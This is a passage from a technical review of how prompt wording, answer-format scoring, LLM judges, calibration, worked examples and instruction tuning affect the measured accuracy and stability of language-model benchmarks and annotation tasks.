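A standard deviation of 28 points is close to the maximum for scores between 25% and 90%. It would be 32.5 points if half the scores were at each end, and about 20 if they were evenly spaced. Gemma-2's scores must therefore have clustered towards the ends of the range, with some templates near its normal accuracy and others near guessing. Pecher and colleagues' minimal MMLU templates showed a similar split, but here every template stated the task and listed the options, so a missing task statement can't be the cause.

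The templates suggest another cause, a conflict between the answer format that the prompt states and the one that the scorer is built to read. Five of the twelve templates require the model to answer in a set phrase, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". If the scorer compares the probabilities of the labels as the next token, it checks for "A" where the template requires "I". Four other templates number the options instead of using letters, which would also cause errors if the scorer checked only for letters. Hua and colleagues don't report accuracy for individual templates, so we can't tell which ones failed.

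Hua and colleagues' explanation is that scorers reject correct answers in unexpected wording. This fits NarrativeQA but not the multiple-choice tests, where the improvement was largest. Label-probability scoring doesn't use any text that the model writes, so it can't reject a synonym. When the researchers switched to the judge, they also switched from next-token probabilities to generated text, in which a model can use the requested phrase or reason before answering. The fall from 28 points to half a point shows that label probabilities can be a poor guide to what an instruction-tuned model would answer. Measuring how much strict text matching adds to the variation would require scoring the same text with both strict matching and the judge.

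The MATH result is better evidence that a good rule-based scorer can be as stable as a judge. However, the MATH templates differ mainly in headings ("Problem" or "Task", "Answer" or "Solution"), and every prompt includes solved examples that show the answer format, so neither scorer was tested on much variation.

Results from two older models are some evidence that model weakness alone doesn't explain the variation. Llama-2-7B-Chat and the first version of Mistral-7B-Instruct are both weaker than Gemma-2, but their average accuracy was also fairly stable when a judge scored their answers. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the judge raised mean accuracy from 37% to 56% and cut the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, mean accuracy barely changed, from 61% to 63%, but the standard deviation fell from 3.9 to 1.0 points.

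### What the human readers found

A judge that accepted every answer would also produce a standard deviation of zero. To rule out this kind of error, Hua and colleagues had three students mark answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates, giving 10,800 verdicts. Chance-corrected agreement between the judge and the students' majority verdict was 0.92. It was lowest on NarrativeQA, at 0.67, where the students also agreed least with one another.

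The students' verdicts also show how much sensitivity remained. On GPQA, they gave the same verdict under all twelve templates for only 52% of the questions. That is a strict measure, because one different verdict out of twelve is enough to break it. The probability that two randomly chosen templates lead to different verdicts on a question is easier to interpret. If *p* is the model's accuracy and κ is the published agreement between templates (Fleiss' kappa), this probability is

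$$D = (1-\kappa) \times 2p(1-p)$$

For Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, κ is 0.77. If accuracy on the 50 questions was about 90%, as on the full test, *D* is about 4%. On GPQA, κ is 0.67, so *D* is at most 16%, whatever the accuracy.

Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct. This is fair for average accuracy on ARC-Challenge but too strong for GPQA, where Gemma-2 got almost half of the questions right with some templates and wrong with others. People scored those answers, so rigid scoring can't explain the changes.

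### When an unstated format matters

Leaving the answer format out of the prompt lowers a score only if the scorer requires a particular format. Suppose the prompt asks whether the review "A warm, funny film with two superb leads" is favourable. A strict scorer accepts only the word "positive" or "negative", while a lenient one accepts any wording with the right meaning.

| Prompt and response | Strict scorer | Lenient scorer |
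|---|---|---|
| Format not stated: "Yes, the reviewer loved it" | Wrong | Right |
| Format stated: "positive" | Right | Right |

The evaluator can prevent the one error in the table by either stating the format or relaxing the scorer, and doing both has no further benefit. For this kind of error, the explanations of Pecher and colleagues and of Hua and colleagues are compatible, because the prompt left out the format and the scorer marked the answer wrong for not matching it.

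The same interaction appears on multiple-choice tests. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) compared several scorers with human readers, using eight models and four prompt settings. The table shows each scorer's agreement with the human readers, where 100 is perfect. The last scorer, xFinder-Llama, is a language model trained to pick out the answer from a response.

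| Scorer | Format not stated | Format stated |
|---|---|---|
| Label probability | 74.7 | 94.1 |
| Pattern matching | 90.7 | 97.9 |
| xFinder-Llama | 95.8 | 98.4 |

Stating the format in the prompt improved agreement by 19.4 points when answers were scored by label probabilities, 7.2 when they were scored by pattern matching and only 2.6 when they were scored by a language model. Switching from pattern matching to the language model improved agreement by 5.1 points when the prompt didn't state the format, but only 0.5 when it did.

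These figures measure scoring errors, which appear as prompt sensitivity when they are more common under some templates than others. For example, suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under each of two templates. If the scorer misses two correct answers under one template and nine under the other, the recorded accuracies are 78% and 71%, a seven-point difference caused entirely by scoring.

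Molfese and colleagues point out that a strict answer format makes the answer easier to extract, while free text lets the model reason first. Requiring a single letter may therefore make scoring more reliable but the answers worse.

A strict scorer can also misjudge answers when the prompt states a format. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) told 36 instruction-tuned models to end their responses with "Final answer: [answer]". Across 15 tasks, they compared pattern matching with an LLM judge that agreed with human annotators 97.5% of the time. Pattern matching understated the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3's accuracy on mathematics by 30.4 points, almost entirely because it couldn't find a final answer in the required form. For the 32-billion-parameter Qwen-3 on multiple choice, it nearly always found the answer but often failed to match it to the reference.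 This understated the model's accuracy by 23.8 points and lowered its ranking by nearly 18 places.

A model can follow the instruction to write "Final answer:" and still give more words than the matcher expects. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that this often happened when answers came from a passage, and Gemma-3 models lost 12 to 31 points. A format instruction can also be underspecified, then, if it sets where the answer goes but not its form.

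They also trained a small 210-million-parameter classifier to decide whether an answer matches the reference. On multiple-choice questions, it was 97.7% accurate when the prompt required the "Final answer" line and 97.6% accurate for free-form answers, after training on answers of the same kind. Pattern matching was only 88.8% accurate even with the required line. Stating the format made practically no difference for the classifier, which is a lenient scorer, as expected from the two-by-two table.

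### What a lenient scorer can't repair

Lenient scoring can't correct for a model misunderstanding the task. If a prompt says only "Classify this sentence" and the model writes "film review", the response is reasonable but doesn't express a sentiment, so a judge with the reference answer "positive" should mark it wrong. The cue "My feedback to the film is" can lead the model to express a sentiment without using the label, or to express none at all. A judge could credit praise that doesn't use the label, but "that I saw it on a plane" contains no opinion to credit.

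The minimal templates of Pecher and colleagues often scored far below chance with string matching, and they would probably score much higher with a judge. It is unclear how much of the gap to the instruction templates would remain, because Pecher and colleagues didn't use a judge and all of Hua and colleagues' multiple-choice templates state the task. A study could distinguish misunderstood tasks from correct answers rejected for their wording by scoring the generated text from both types of template with both a string matcher and a judge.

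In such a study, an overly lenient judge might hide the misunderstanding. Molfese and colleagues found that LLM-based extractors sometimes solved the question themselves instead of extracting the model's answer, and that they missed self-contradictory responses. A judge that can see the review might likewise record a vague continuation as "positive" because the review is positive. The score would then partly measure how well the judge classifies reviews.

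Giving the judge a reference answer limits this problem but creates others. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges without a reference tend to accept too many wrong answers, while judges with only a reference give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits. Averaging several judges doesn't remove an error that they all make. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced the reference with a wrong answer and found that many judges relied on their own knowledge instead. Common changes to the judge's prompt didn't solve the problem. This matters most for disputed or very difficult questions, where the judge's own belief is more likely to conflict with the reference.

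### How sensitive are the judges?

LLM judges are also sensitive to their prompts. Hua and colleagues kept the judge's prompt fixed within each benchmark, so its wording can't by itself explain the differences between their twelve templates. But a different judge prompt could produce a different accuracy or ranking. They tried a second judge model on ARC-Challenge but don't report testing reworded judge prompts.

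Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured this effect in reply to Hua and colleagues. They gave 25 judge models 880 items from four tasks, with two wordings of the instruction for each item. In one pair, "Is this statement factually correct?" became "Is the following statement accurate?", and both versions allowed only yes or no. They also repeated the identical prompt, because a judge can change its verdict even when the wording stays the same. Their measure is

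$$\Delta = \text{agreement across wordings} - \text{agreement on the repeated prompt}$$

For example, Llama 3 8B always gave the same rating for a summary's coherence when the prompt was repeated, but only 66.8% of the time when it was reworded, so its Δ is −33.2 points. Across the judges that were reasonably consistent on repeated prompts, rewording lowered agreement by an average of 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. After allowing for similarities between models from the same company, only the effects for coherence and factual accuracy were clearly larger than 2 points, the study's threshold for an important difference.

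Coherence was the only task rated on a five-point scale, and its average loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points when Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the ratings into high and low. Much of the instability therefore came from judges moving between neighbouring ratings. Hua and colleagues' judge had a reference answer and gave only a yes-or-no verdict, so their results are probably less sensitive to the judge's prompt than the five-point coherence ratings were.

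Subasic and colleagues tested a task closer to theirs, in which judges rated an answer's correctness against a reference, but on a five-point scale. They used five judge models and five wordings of each judge prompt. Average agreement between the wordings was 0.47, compared with 0.89 when they repeated one prompt across a range of tasks. Agreement varied greatly by judge, with 0.85 for GPT-OSS-120B and 0.20 for Qwen3-VL. For yes-or-no questions about the quality of a dialogue, average agreement was lower, between 0.26 and 0.39. Reducing the number of possible verdicts evidently doesn't ensure agreement if the criterion is vague.

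The wording of the judge prompt could also change which model came first. When the judges rated answers to SQuAD v2, a reading-comprehension test, models changed rank in 43.3% of comparisons between judge prompts. One of the four models ranked anywhere from first to last, depending on the prompt. Each comparison used only 100 answers, so models of similar quality could easily swap places. In one dialogue task, however, the ranking was the same under every judge prompt.

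Two smaller measurements are harder to interpret. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two OpenAI models choose the better of two responses to ten questions, 20 times with each of two prompts. The majority verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. But the response pairs were deliberately close in quality, and one prompt added step-by-step instructions, so the wording wasn't the only difference. In a larger experiment with an unchanged prompt, 13.6% of the verdicts differed from the majority, so chance may explain some of the five changes. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) found a smaller effect. One judge gave the same verdict on 275 of 299 conversations after the researchers changed the output format and had it give its reasons before the verdict. They didn't repeat the original prompt, so we can't tell how many of the 24 changes were due to the new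 wording.

Combining several judge prompts can reduce this sensitivity. On three datasets with human ratings, Subasic and colleagues found that the average score from five prompts correlated with the human ratings at 0.54 or 0.55, compared with 0.42 to 0.49 for the default prompt alone. Keeping only verdicts that more than half of the prompts agreed on raised the correlation further, to between 0.55 and 0.63, but that method leaves out the items on which the prompts disagreed most. The researchers note that part of the improvement may come from judging each item several times, which an evaluator could also do with a single prompt.

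## Can examples, calibration or instruction tuning make up for a missing specification?

Solved examples often make up for a missing specification, but they can lower a model's accuracy. When Pecher and colleagues added two examples per label to their minimal templates for film reviews, one instruction-tuned model's accuracy rose from 84.76% to 95.1%, while a base model's fell from 82.6% to 56.57%. Calibration corrects a model's bias towards some labels, which can improve answers under a vague prompt even though it adds no information about the task. Instruction tuning usually helps too, but it tends to help more when the prompt contains an instruction.

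### What each remedy adds

Solved examples show the labels and the format. They also suggest the task, but they can leave it ambiguous, as in Tamkin and colleagues' experiment with the animal and the location.

Instruction tuning changes a model's default behavior, making it more likely to treat a text as a request and to answer briefly. This helps with a bare multiple-choice question, where the request is easy to guess, but the prompt "My feedback to the film is" still doesn't indicate that the evaluator wants one of two words.

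In calibration, the evaluator measures the model's bias towards each label before giving it any real test items, and then corrects the label probabilities for that bias. The prompt and the model stay the same.

### How calibration works

Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-3 one negative and one positive film review as examples, followed by "N/A" in place of a third review. The model should have had no preference, but it gave "Positive" 61.8% of the probability. The order of the examples can create this kind of bias. After three positive examples followed by one negative, the smallest GPT-3 labelled nearly 90% of reviews negative. Word frequency also biases the model's predictions. When classifying DBPedia encyclopedia articles, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although the test set contains equal numbers of each.

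Their method, contextual calibration, divides each label's probability by its probability for an input without content. Let $p_i$ be the probability of label *i* for the test item and $c_i$ its probability for the empty input, with each set rescaled to add up to one across the labels. The calibrated probability is

$$q_i = \frac{p_i / c_i}{\sum_j p_j / c_j}$$

Suppose the empty input gives "positive" 0.7 and "negative" 0.3, and a real review gives 0.6 and 0.4. Dividing gives 0.6/0.7 ≈ 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 ≈ 1.33. After rescaling, "positive" has 0.39 and "negative" has 0.61, so the answer flips. The review made the model less inclined to answer "positive" than it was with no review at all, and calibration treats that as evidence of a negative review. (Zhao and colleagues apply a softmax in the last step instead of rescaling, which gives the same winner.)

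With two labels, this amounts to moving the threshold for "positive" from 0.5 to 0.7. For one of their prompts, Zhao and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.68 would have made GPT-3 94% accurate. In terms of logarithms,

$$\log\frac{q_+}{q_-} = \log\frac{p_+}{p_-} - \log\frac{c_+}{c_-}$$

The last term is the same for every review under a given template. Calibration can therefore move the dividing line between positive and negative reviews, but it can't change how the reviews rank from most to least positive. If the model's probabilities contain no information about the review, calibration can't add any.

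Calibration can still correct an error caused by a vague prompt. In the invented Bayesian example, the model gave the classification task a probability of only 0.02, and the mixed review scored 0.01254 for "negative" and 0.01236 for "positive". Suppose that, with an empty review, the classification task splits evenly between the labels, while ordinary prose still gives "negative" 0.003 and "positive" 0.002. The empty review then scores 0.01294 for "negative" and 0.01196 for "positive". Dividing the mixed review's scores by these gives 0.97 for "negative" and 1.03 for "positive", the right answer, even though the model is still just as unsure of the task.

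Calibration greatly improved GPT-3's accuracy, but its effect on variance was less consistent. With the bare template for news topics and no examples, it raised the largest model's accuracy from 43.9% to 73.9%. With four examples, it lowered the smallest model's standard deviation on film reviews from 10.2 to 7.8 points but raised it on TREC question classification from 11.5 to 13.2.

The choice of empty input also affects the result. In one test on film reviews, accuracy was 66.5% without calibration, 69.1% with "the" as the empty input, and 79.4% with "the man." An input that looks empty can still favour one label. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task where the model decides whether a sentence answers a question. With "N/A" in place of both, the model favoured "entailment", apparently because the two strings matched. The paper instead estimates the bias by averaging each label's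 log probability over a batch of real test items, then subtracts that average.

Batch calibration assumes that the labels are roughly balanced. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared robustness methods, including on data where 90% of the items belonged to one class. All the methods did worse on this data, but batch calibration declined the most because it corrected a real imbalance in the data as if it were a bias in the model.

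### Examples and calibration with minimal prompts

Pecher and colleagues tested both remedies on their minimal templates, using an empty string for calibration. The table shows mean accuracy under label-probability scoring, with the standard deviation over ten templates in brackets.

| Model | Dataset | No remedy | Calibration | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1, tuned | SST2 | 84.76 (4.04) | 83.41 (4.35) | 95.1 (0.38) |
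| LLaMA-3.1, tuned | MMLU | 51.24 (20.67) | 51.95 (19.87) | 66.73 (2.38) |
| LLaMA-3.1, base | SST2 | 69.21 (7.25) | 70.3 (7.35) | 75.07 (20.02) |
| LLaMA-3.2, base | SST2 | 82.6 (5.06) | 83.27 (4.69) | 56.57 (11.61) |
| LLaMA-2, base | AG News | 60.45 (7.62) | 45.9 (7.87) | 76.78 (1.34) |

The first two rows are the best evidence that examples can make up for a missing specification. On SST2, the deviation remaining with examples is 0.38 points, so the choice of minimal template hardly matters, even though the templates suggest quite different things to write. On MMLU, examples removed nearly all of a very large deviation.

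With examples, base LLaMA-3.1's mean accuracy on film reviews rose 6 points to 75%, but its deviation across templates almost tripled to 20 points. This suggests that examples worked very well under some templates and left accuracy close to chance under others. An evaluator who tried only one template could have reported either result.

Base LLaMA-3.2 is the clearest failure. Examples raised its label mass on film reviews from 0.008 to 0.16, but its accuracy fell to not much better than chance. The model evidently learned which words to produce but often chose the wrong one. It gave "positive" more than twice the average probability of "negative", so a lean towards "positive" is a plausible cause. The labels were balanced, but their order could still have created a lean. Calibration, which is meant to correct such a lean, raised accuracy only to 57.92%. Either the empty string was a poor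 way to measure the lean, or the low accuracy had another cause.

Pecher and colleagues' figures don't support their description of calibration's benefits as similar to those of examples, "although slightly smaller and less consistent". On AG News, calibration lowered accuracy by 15 points, while examples raised it by 16. Their argument that the two remedies target the same problem is also weak. It rests on the finding that combining them brought little further improvement, but calibration brought little improvement without examples either.

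Under generation scoring, adding examples to minimal templates raised base LLaMA-3.1's accuracy on AG News from 3.46% to 74.31%. But adding them to instruction templates lowered base LLaMA-3.2's accuracy on MMLU from 34% to less than 2%. The scoring method may explain this drop. After several solved questions, a base model is likely to answer the next one and then write another question and answer. If it names two different letters in the 50 tokens it generates, the scorer records a failure. Cutting off the output at the first line break would test this explanation.

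### Why did examples change nothing in some settings?

Adding examples to the instruction templates barely changed the results on SST2 and AG News. Base LLaMA-3.1's accuracy on AG News was 62.85% with and without them. On SST2, its average probability for "negative" went from 0.22787 to 0.22753 and for "positive" from 0.29821 to 0.29860. The other models, including the tuned ones, show the same pattern.

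Pecher and colleagues don't explain this. The instructions may have made the examples redundant, but that would explain similar accuracies, not label probabilities that agree to three decimal places. Adding four reviews or eight news articles before the test item should change the probabilities at least slightly more than that, if only because the prompt is several times longer. On MMLU, the same model's probabilities did change, and its accuracy rose from 57.01% to 63.1%. The examples may never have reached the models in the SST2 and AG News runs, but the paper doesn't give enough information to tell.

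This affects one of the paper's main recommendations, to combine instruction prompts with examples. Only the MMLU results clearly test that combination. On AG News, base LLaMA-2 scored 76.78% using minimal templates with examples and 49.41% using instruction templates with examples, but that comparison means little if the instruction prompts in fact contained no examples.

### Instruction tuning, chat templates and padding tokens

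Instruction tuning raised base LLaMA-2's accuracy on AG News from 60.45% to 61.57% with minimal templates and from 49.44% to 70.36% with instruction templates. We would expect this pattern if tuning mostly teaches a model to use the instructions it gets. But LLaMA-3.1 gained almost 16 points on film reviews with minimal templates. On MMLU, tuning raised LLaMA-3.1's mean with minimal templates by 8 points, but it also raised the standard deviation from 14.39 to 20.67. Pecher and colleagues caution that the developers may have tuned the models on the datasets used in the tests, which could affect all these gains.

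Tuned models normally receive prompts in a chat template, which adds markers for the user's turn and for the start of the model's reply. For tuned LLaMA-3.1 on MMLU, adding these markers to the minimal templates raised accuracy under generation scoring from 39.22% to 68.64% and cut the deviation from 16.49 to 1.84. The last marker signals that an answer comes next, although none of the markers describe the task or the labels. This fits the earlier inference that some minimal MMLU templates failed because they lacked an answer cue.

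The same markers hurt label-probability scoring. Tuned LLaMA-3.1's accuracy on MMLU fell from 51.24% to 47.8%. On film reviews with minimal templates, tuned LLaMA-2 scored 49.08% with a standard deviation of zero, so it probably gave every review the same label. When a model opens its reply with a space or a phrase such as "The answer", the probabilities of its first token carry little useful information.

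Padding tokens did even more damage in Pecher and colleagues' tests. *Beyond the Next Token* (2025) proposes adding empty tokens after the prompt and combining the model's predictions at several later positions, in case the label fits better a few words further on. Across seven datasets, this raised average accuracy and lowered the deviation between prompts, with the best results at a setting of about five. Pecher and colleagues tried a version that appends a larger number of unknown-word tokens, and base LLaMA-3.2 scored 50.92% on film reviews under every template, minimal or instruction. That is exactly 100 minus 49.08, so the model apparently settled on the opposite label. The method may depend on choosing a token that the model treats as blank, and Pecher and colleagues acknowledge that other model families would need different tokens.

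### Training models to ignore the wording

A more ambitious remedy is to train a model on many phrasings of the same task, so that it learns to respond to all of them alike. Seleznyov and colleagues tried a version of this, training only a small set of added parameters on prompts in varied formats. Accuracy rose considerably, but the spread across formats was smaller than with ordinary two-example prompting in only one of eight models.

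*Prompt-Robust Language Models* (Sadrieh and Štefánik, 2026) compared several training methods on four base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. The models were trained on 48 datasets and tested on 11 datasets from other tasks. Answers were scored with Rouge-L, which measures from 0 to 1 how much of the reference answer's wording appears in the same order in the output. For three of the four models, examples were a poor substitute for tuning. The smallest Llama model, for example, scored 0.051 without training, 0.192 with four examples in the prompt and 0.479 after ordinary instruction tuning with one template per dataset. Qwen3-8B, which was already strong, did slightly better with examples (0.660) than with ordinary tuning (0.634).

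Training on several templates helped further. On the smallest Llama model, it raised the score under the worst template from 0.210 to 0.363. But the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40% to 57% of performance under every training method.

PPCL and CoIN are more elaborate methods that add a term to the training loss. PPCL penalises differences between the output probabilities for two phrasings, and CoIN rewards similar internal states for phrasings with the same meaning. Neither reliably beat plain training on varied templates. Both changed the quantity they targeted, but the change didn't carry over to new tasks or, with CoIN, to the point in the prompt where the model starts its answer.

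In his thesis, Sadrieh looks for the cause in how training combines templates. For each template, training computes a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the proposed change to every parameter. For 57% of the parameters in the smaller Llama model, at least two templates produced changes in opposite directions. Suppose three templates produce changes of +4, +1 and −2 for one parameter. Ordinary training averages them to +1. Sadrieh's Prompt-TIES first drops the smallest changes for each template, then finds the sign with the larger total and averages only the changes with that sign. In this example the sign is plus and the average is +2.5. Prompt-DARE drops changes at random instead of by size.

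In the two small models, these methods roughly halved the variance of a question's score across templates, counting only questions that the model could answer under at least one template. The advantage disappeared in the 8-billion-parameter models, where training adjusted only a small set of added parameters. The methods also did little to improve scores under the worst templates. Sadrieh inspected six difficult questions and found that, with Prompt-TIES, the small Llama model gave the same answer under every template for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

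### What a successful remedy shows about the cause

Pecher and colleagues take the success of examples as a sign that missing information caused most of the sensitivity, but a remedy can work without supplying missing information. Seleznyov and colleagues used prompts that stated the task and included two examples, and batch calibration still significantly reduced the spread across formats in six of eight models. Calibration corrects a bias towards certain labels, which can occur even when the prompt is complete.

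On DBPedia, one example raised the largest GPT-3 model's accuracy from 22% to 79.3%, but calibration without any example raised it to 59.7%. About two-thirds of the improvement was therefore possible without giving the model more information about the task, so improvement from an example doesn't prove that the prompt was underspecified. For the smallest GPT-3 model, one example lowered accuracy from 36.0% to 25.9%, because the model often repeated that example's label. Calibration then raised it to 61.6%. A prompt may therefore be underspecified even if adding an example doesn't help, since the example can supply missing information and introduce a new bias at the same time.

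A fairer test is to compare how much examples help with and without an instruction in the prompt. If examples mainly fill in missing information, they should help more with minimal templates. Of the three datasets, only MMLU showed a clear effect of examples with both types of template.

| Model on MMLU | Minimal | Minimal with examples | Instruction | Instruction with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
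| LLaMA-3.1, tuned | 51.24 (20.67) | 66.73 (2.38) | 68.86 (0.73) | 69.39 (0.23) |
| LLaMA-2, tuned | 45.63 (15.24) | 48.52 (13.16) | 55.59 (0.77) | 56.89 (0.26) |
| LLaMA-2, base | 37.62 (12.3) | 45.83 (14.59) | 41.58 (2.17) | 57.42 (0.39) |

Tuned LLaMA-3.1 behaves as the underspecification hypothesis predicts. Examples added 15.5 points to the minimal templates and only half a point to the instruction templates, leaving their final scores close. Base LLaMA-2 instead gained more with instructions (16 points) than with minimal templates (8 points). Its deviation with minimal templates rose from 12.3 to 14.59 points, so the examples probably didn't fix all the templates that had failed. For this older model, instructions and examples seem to work together, and neither replaces the other.

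Even the LLaMA-3.1 result does not show which missing part of the specification the examples supplied. An evaluator could test this by shuffling the answers among the examples, which keeps the letters and the layout but breaks the link between each question and its answer. If accuracy stayed near 67%, that would mean the model had needed only the answer format.

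## Do newer and larger models still need a full specification?

Newer and larger models still need a full specification when a task depends on a concept they don't already know. Çelebi and Penczynski found that GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model from March 2026, graded strategic reasoning correctly 47% of the time after a one-line instruction and 81% of the time after the full text of a codebook. On the more familiar task of spotting promises, the same kind of text added only one point. The average accuracy of large models depends less on a prompt's wording and layout, but changing either can still change individual answers.

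### Varying information and presentation separately

Çelebi and Penczynski started from three codebooks that economists had written for human annotators. One explains how to decide whether a chat message contains a promise or just empty talk. Its 1,494 test items come from a public goods game, in which players choose how much to pay into a common pool. The other two explain how to grade the strategic reasoning in messages. One covers 493 messages from a voting game (levels 0 to 3), and the other covers 851 from coordination games (levels 0 to 5). Roughly, level-0 players don't think about what others will do, and players at each higher level respond to players one level below.

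They split each codebook into classification instructions, a description of the experiment, worked examples and, for strategic reasoning, the theory behind the levels. They could then shorten or remove each part separately. The minimal prompt replaces the classification instructions with a sentence such as "Classify the player's level of strategic thinking as 0, 1, 2, or 3" and omits the other parts. Even this prompt is about as informative as Pecher and colleagues' instruction prompts, so the experiment doesn't test bare cues.

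The other three models were the smaller GPT 5.4-nano and two versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen 3.5, with 397 billion and 9 billion parameters. The four models received about 703,000 requests. Every prompt required the same structured output, which let a program read the label directly, so differences between prompts are unlikely to come from rigid scoring.

To compare two prompts, Çelebi and Penczynski used McNemar's test on the same messages. If a model is right on *b* messages only under the first prompt and on *c* messages only under the second, the test statistic is approximately

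$$z = \frac{|b - c|}{\sqrt{b + c}}$$

They counted a difference as significant at the 0.1% level, which requires *z* to be above about 3.3. If 50 of the 493 voting messages change between right and wrong, the split must be about 37 to 13 to reach significance. That is a difference in accuracy of roughly five points, so the test can miss smaller effects. If 25 messages change in each direction, *z* is zero, even though about a tenth of the results have changed.

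### Familiar and unfamiliar concepts

The table shows each model's accuracy with the minimal prompt, the full text of the codebook, and the full text plus its worked examples. An answer counts as correct if it matches the label two human annotators agreed on.

| Model | Promises | Strategic reasoning (voting) | Strategic reasoning (coordination) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73.2 → 74.2 → 88.2 | 47.4 → 81.3 → 84.0 | 49.6 → 81.0 → 81.7 |
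| GPT 5.4-nano | 60.9 → 64.3 → 72.0 | 52.5 → 70.2 → 78.3 | 53.1 → 68.9 → 70.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5 → 66.2 → 86.7 | 50.1 → 83.0 → 83.6 | 43.6 → 74.6 → 77.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1 → 63.3 → 78.5 | 53.1 → 70.8 → 82.8 | 38.8 → 64.4 → 68.2 |

The larger models still needed a full specification, and they gained more from it than the small models did. With the minimal prompt, GPT 5.4 was no better than the small models at grading the voting messages. This makes sense, because even a very capable model can't infer from a minimal prompt where a particular group of researchers draws the line between level 1 and level 2. On strategic reasoning, the full text added 31 to 34 points for the two large models, compared with 16 to 26 for the small ones.

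Çelebi and Penczynski explain the contrast between the tasks by distinguishing recognition from learning. People often write about promises, so a model has seen the concept in training and only has to recognise which concept the label refers to. The levels of strategic reasoning are a technical idea from game theory, which the model has to learn largely from the prompt. The same amount of text can therefore be enough to specify one task but not another.

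The worked examples suggest that a familiar label can still leave a task underspecified. On promises, they raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 14 points when added to the full text, and by almost 17 when added to the minimal prompt. If the model had only needed to recognise a familiar concept, 21 examples shouldn't have helped so much. It could presumably identify a clear promise but not which borderline messages these annotators would count as one, and the written definitions didn't make that clear. The annotators also had trouble with this, since their agreement on promises was only 0.48 (where 1 is perfect) before they resolved their differences.

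*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (Mishra, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence for the distinction, using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that takes both missed and false labels into account. Replacing a plain list of labels with the codebook lowered F1 by about 0.01 for both Mistral-7B and Llama-3.3-70B on news reports of US protests, where the categories have ordinary names such as "rally" and "march". The same change raised F1 by 0.10 and 0.11 on reports of political violence in Pakistan, where the categories depend partly on who attacked whom.

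They also tested whether models follow a definition that conflicts with its label, by rearranging the definitions so that each appeared under the wrong label. On the protest reports, Mistral-7B kept to the label's usual meaning 56% of the time and followed the new definition 11% of the time. Further training on labelled texts made both models tested keep to the usual meanings more often, by 5 to 29 points depending on the dataset. It reliably improved a model's ability to follow the new definitions in only one of six cases, by two points.

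A human annotator might take a swapped definition for a printing error, so ignoring it isn't clearly a mistake. Both models are also small, at 7 and 8 billion parameters. Still, the result suggests that models may rely on label names when the names are familiar, which would explain why a full codebook can have little effect in those cases.

### Does presentation still matter?

Çelebi and Penczynski compared their standard layout, which has headers and bullet lists, with four others, including plain text. This gives 12 comparisons per model across the three tasks. With the minimal prompt, 12 of the 48 comparisons showed a significant difference in accuracy, and half of those came from the smallest Qwen model. With the full text, only 2 of the 48 did. None of the alternatives was consistently better or worse, so an evaluator couldn't have used these results to choose a layout for the next task.

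The paper's summary that such changes have no significant effect on GPT 5.4 is slightly too strong. With the minimal prompt, the layout made a significant difference in 3 of 12 comparisons for GPT 5.4 and 1 of 12 for GPT 5.4-nano. These counts don't measure the size of the effects, but they give no sign that the larger model was more robust with this prompt.

With the full text, GPT 5.4's performance changed little when the prompt was altered. Çelebi and Penczynski translated the codebook into Turkish or German and back into English, which changed accuracy by less than one point for every model when the prompt had no examples. Adding irrelevant text did not significantly affect GPT 5.4, and the model performed about as well with the raw codebook, including its payment instructions and software notes. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that such stability could indicate when a prompt contains enough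 information.

One supposedly superficial change, adding a sentence that names the domain (such as "classify messages from a coordination game"), raised GPT 5.4's accuracy even with the full text, by 2.9 points on promises and 3.6 points on the coordination messages. Giving the model a role, such as behavioural economist, never had a significant effect by itself when the full text was present.

The domain sentence, which Çelebi and Penczynski treat as framing, is better described as information because it tells the model what kind of game the players were in. Although the codebook already describes the rules, the name of a game can also point the model to a research literature that the rules alone don't identify. On this reading, even the full codebook had left out something useful. On the coordination messages, the domain sentence added 3.6 points, far less than the 31 added by the codebook's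 text, but on promises it added 2.9 points, compared with a single point from the codebook's text.

The choice of test items probably makes the models look more stable than they would be in ordinary use. Çelebi and Penczynski kept only messages on which both annotators agreed, and Nakamura and colleagues found that most models changed their answers more often on texts that divided human coders. Çelebi and Penczynski also describe their material as a best case, with precise codebooks and players who write within a narrow vocabulary. Models might be less stable on tweets or parliamentary speeches.

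Sadrieh argues instead that larger models remain about as sensitive to prompts as smaller ones. His figures come from a 2024 study by Cao and colleagues, in which the standard deviation across prompts rose from 0.133 for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model to 0.156 for the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart. These results are good evidence that size alone didn't fix the problem in 2023, when Meta released those models, but weak evidence about models released three years later, which differ in training as well as size.

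### Can reasoning replace missing information?

Many current models can write out intermediate steps before they answer, which might let them work out what a vague prompt means. Çelebi and Penczynski tested this by turning reasoning on and off. The accuracies with reasoning in the next table are calculated from the differences they published for GPT 5.4 at high effort, without worked examples.

| Prompt | Promises | Voting | Coordination |
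|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal | 73.2 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Minimal, with reasoning | 82.7 | 35.9 | 69.3 |
| Full text | 74.2 | 81.3 | 81.0 |
| Full text, with reasoning | 73.0 | 82.5 | 81.0 |

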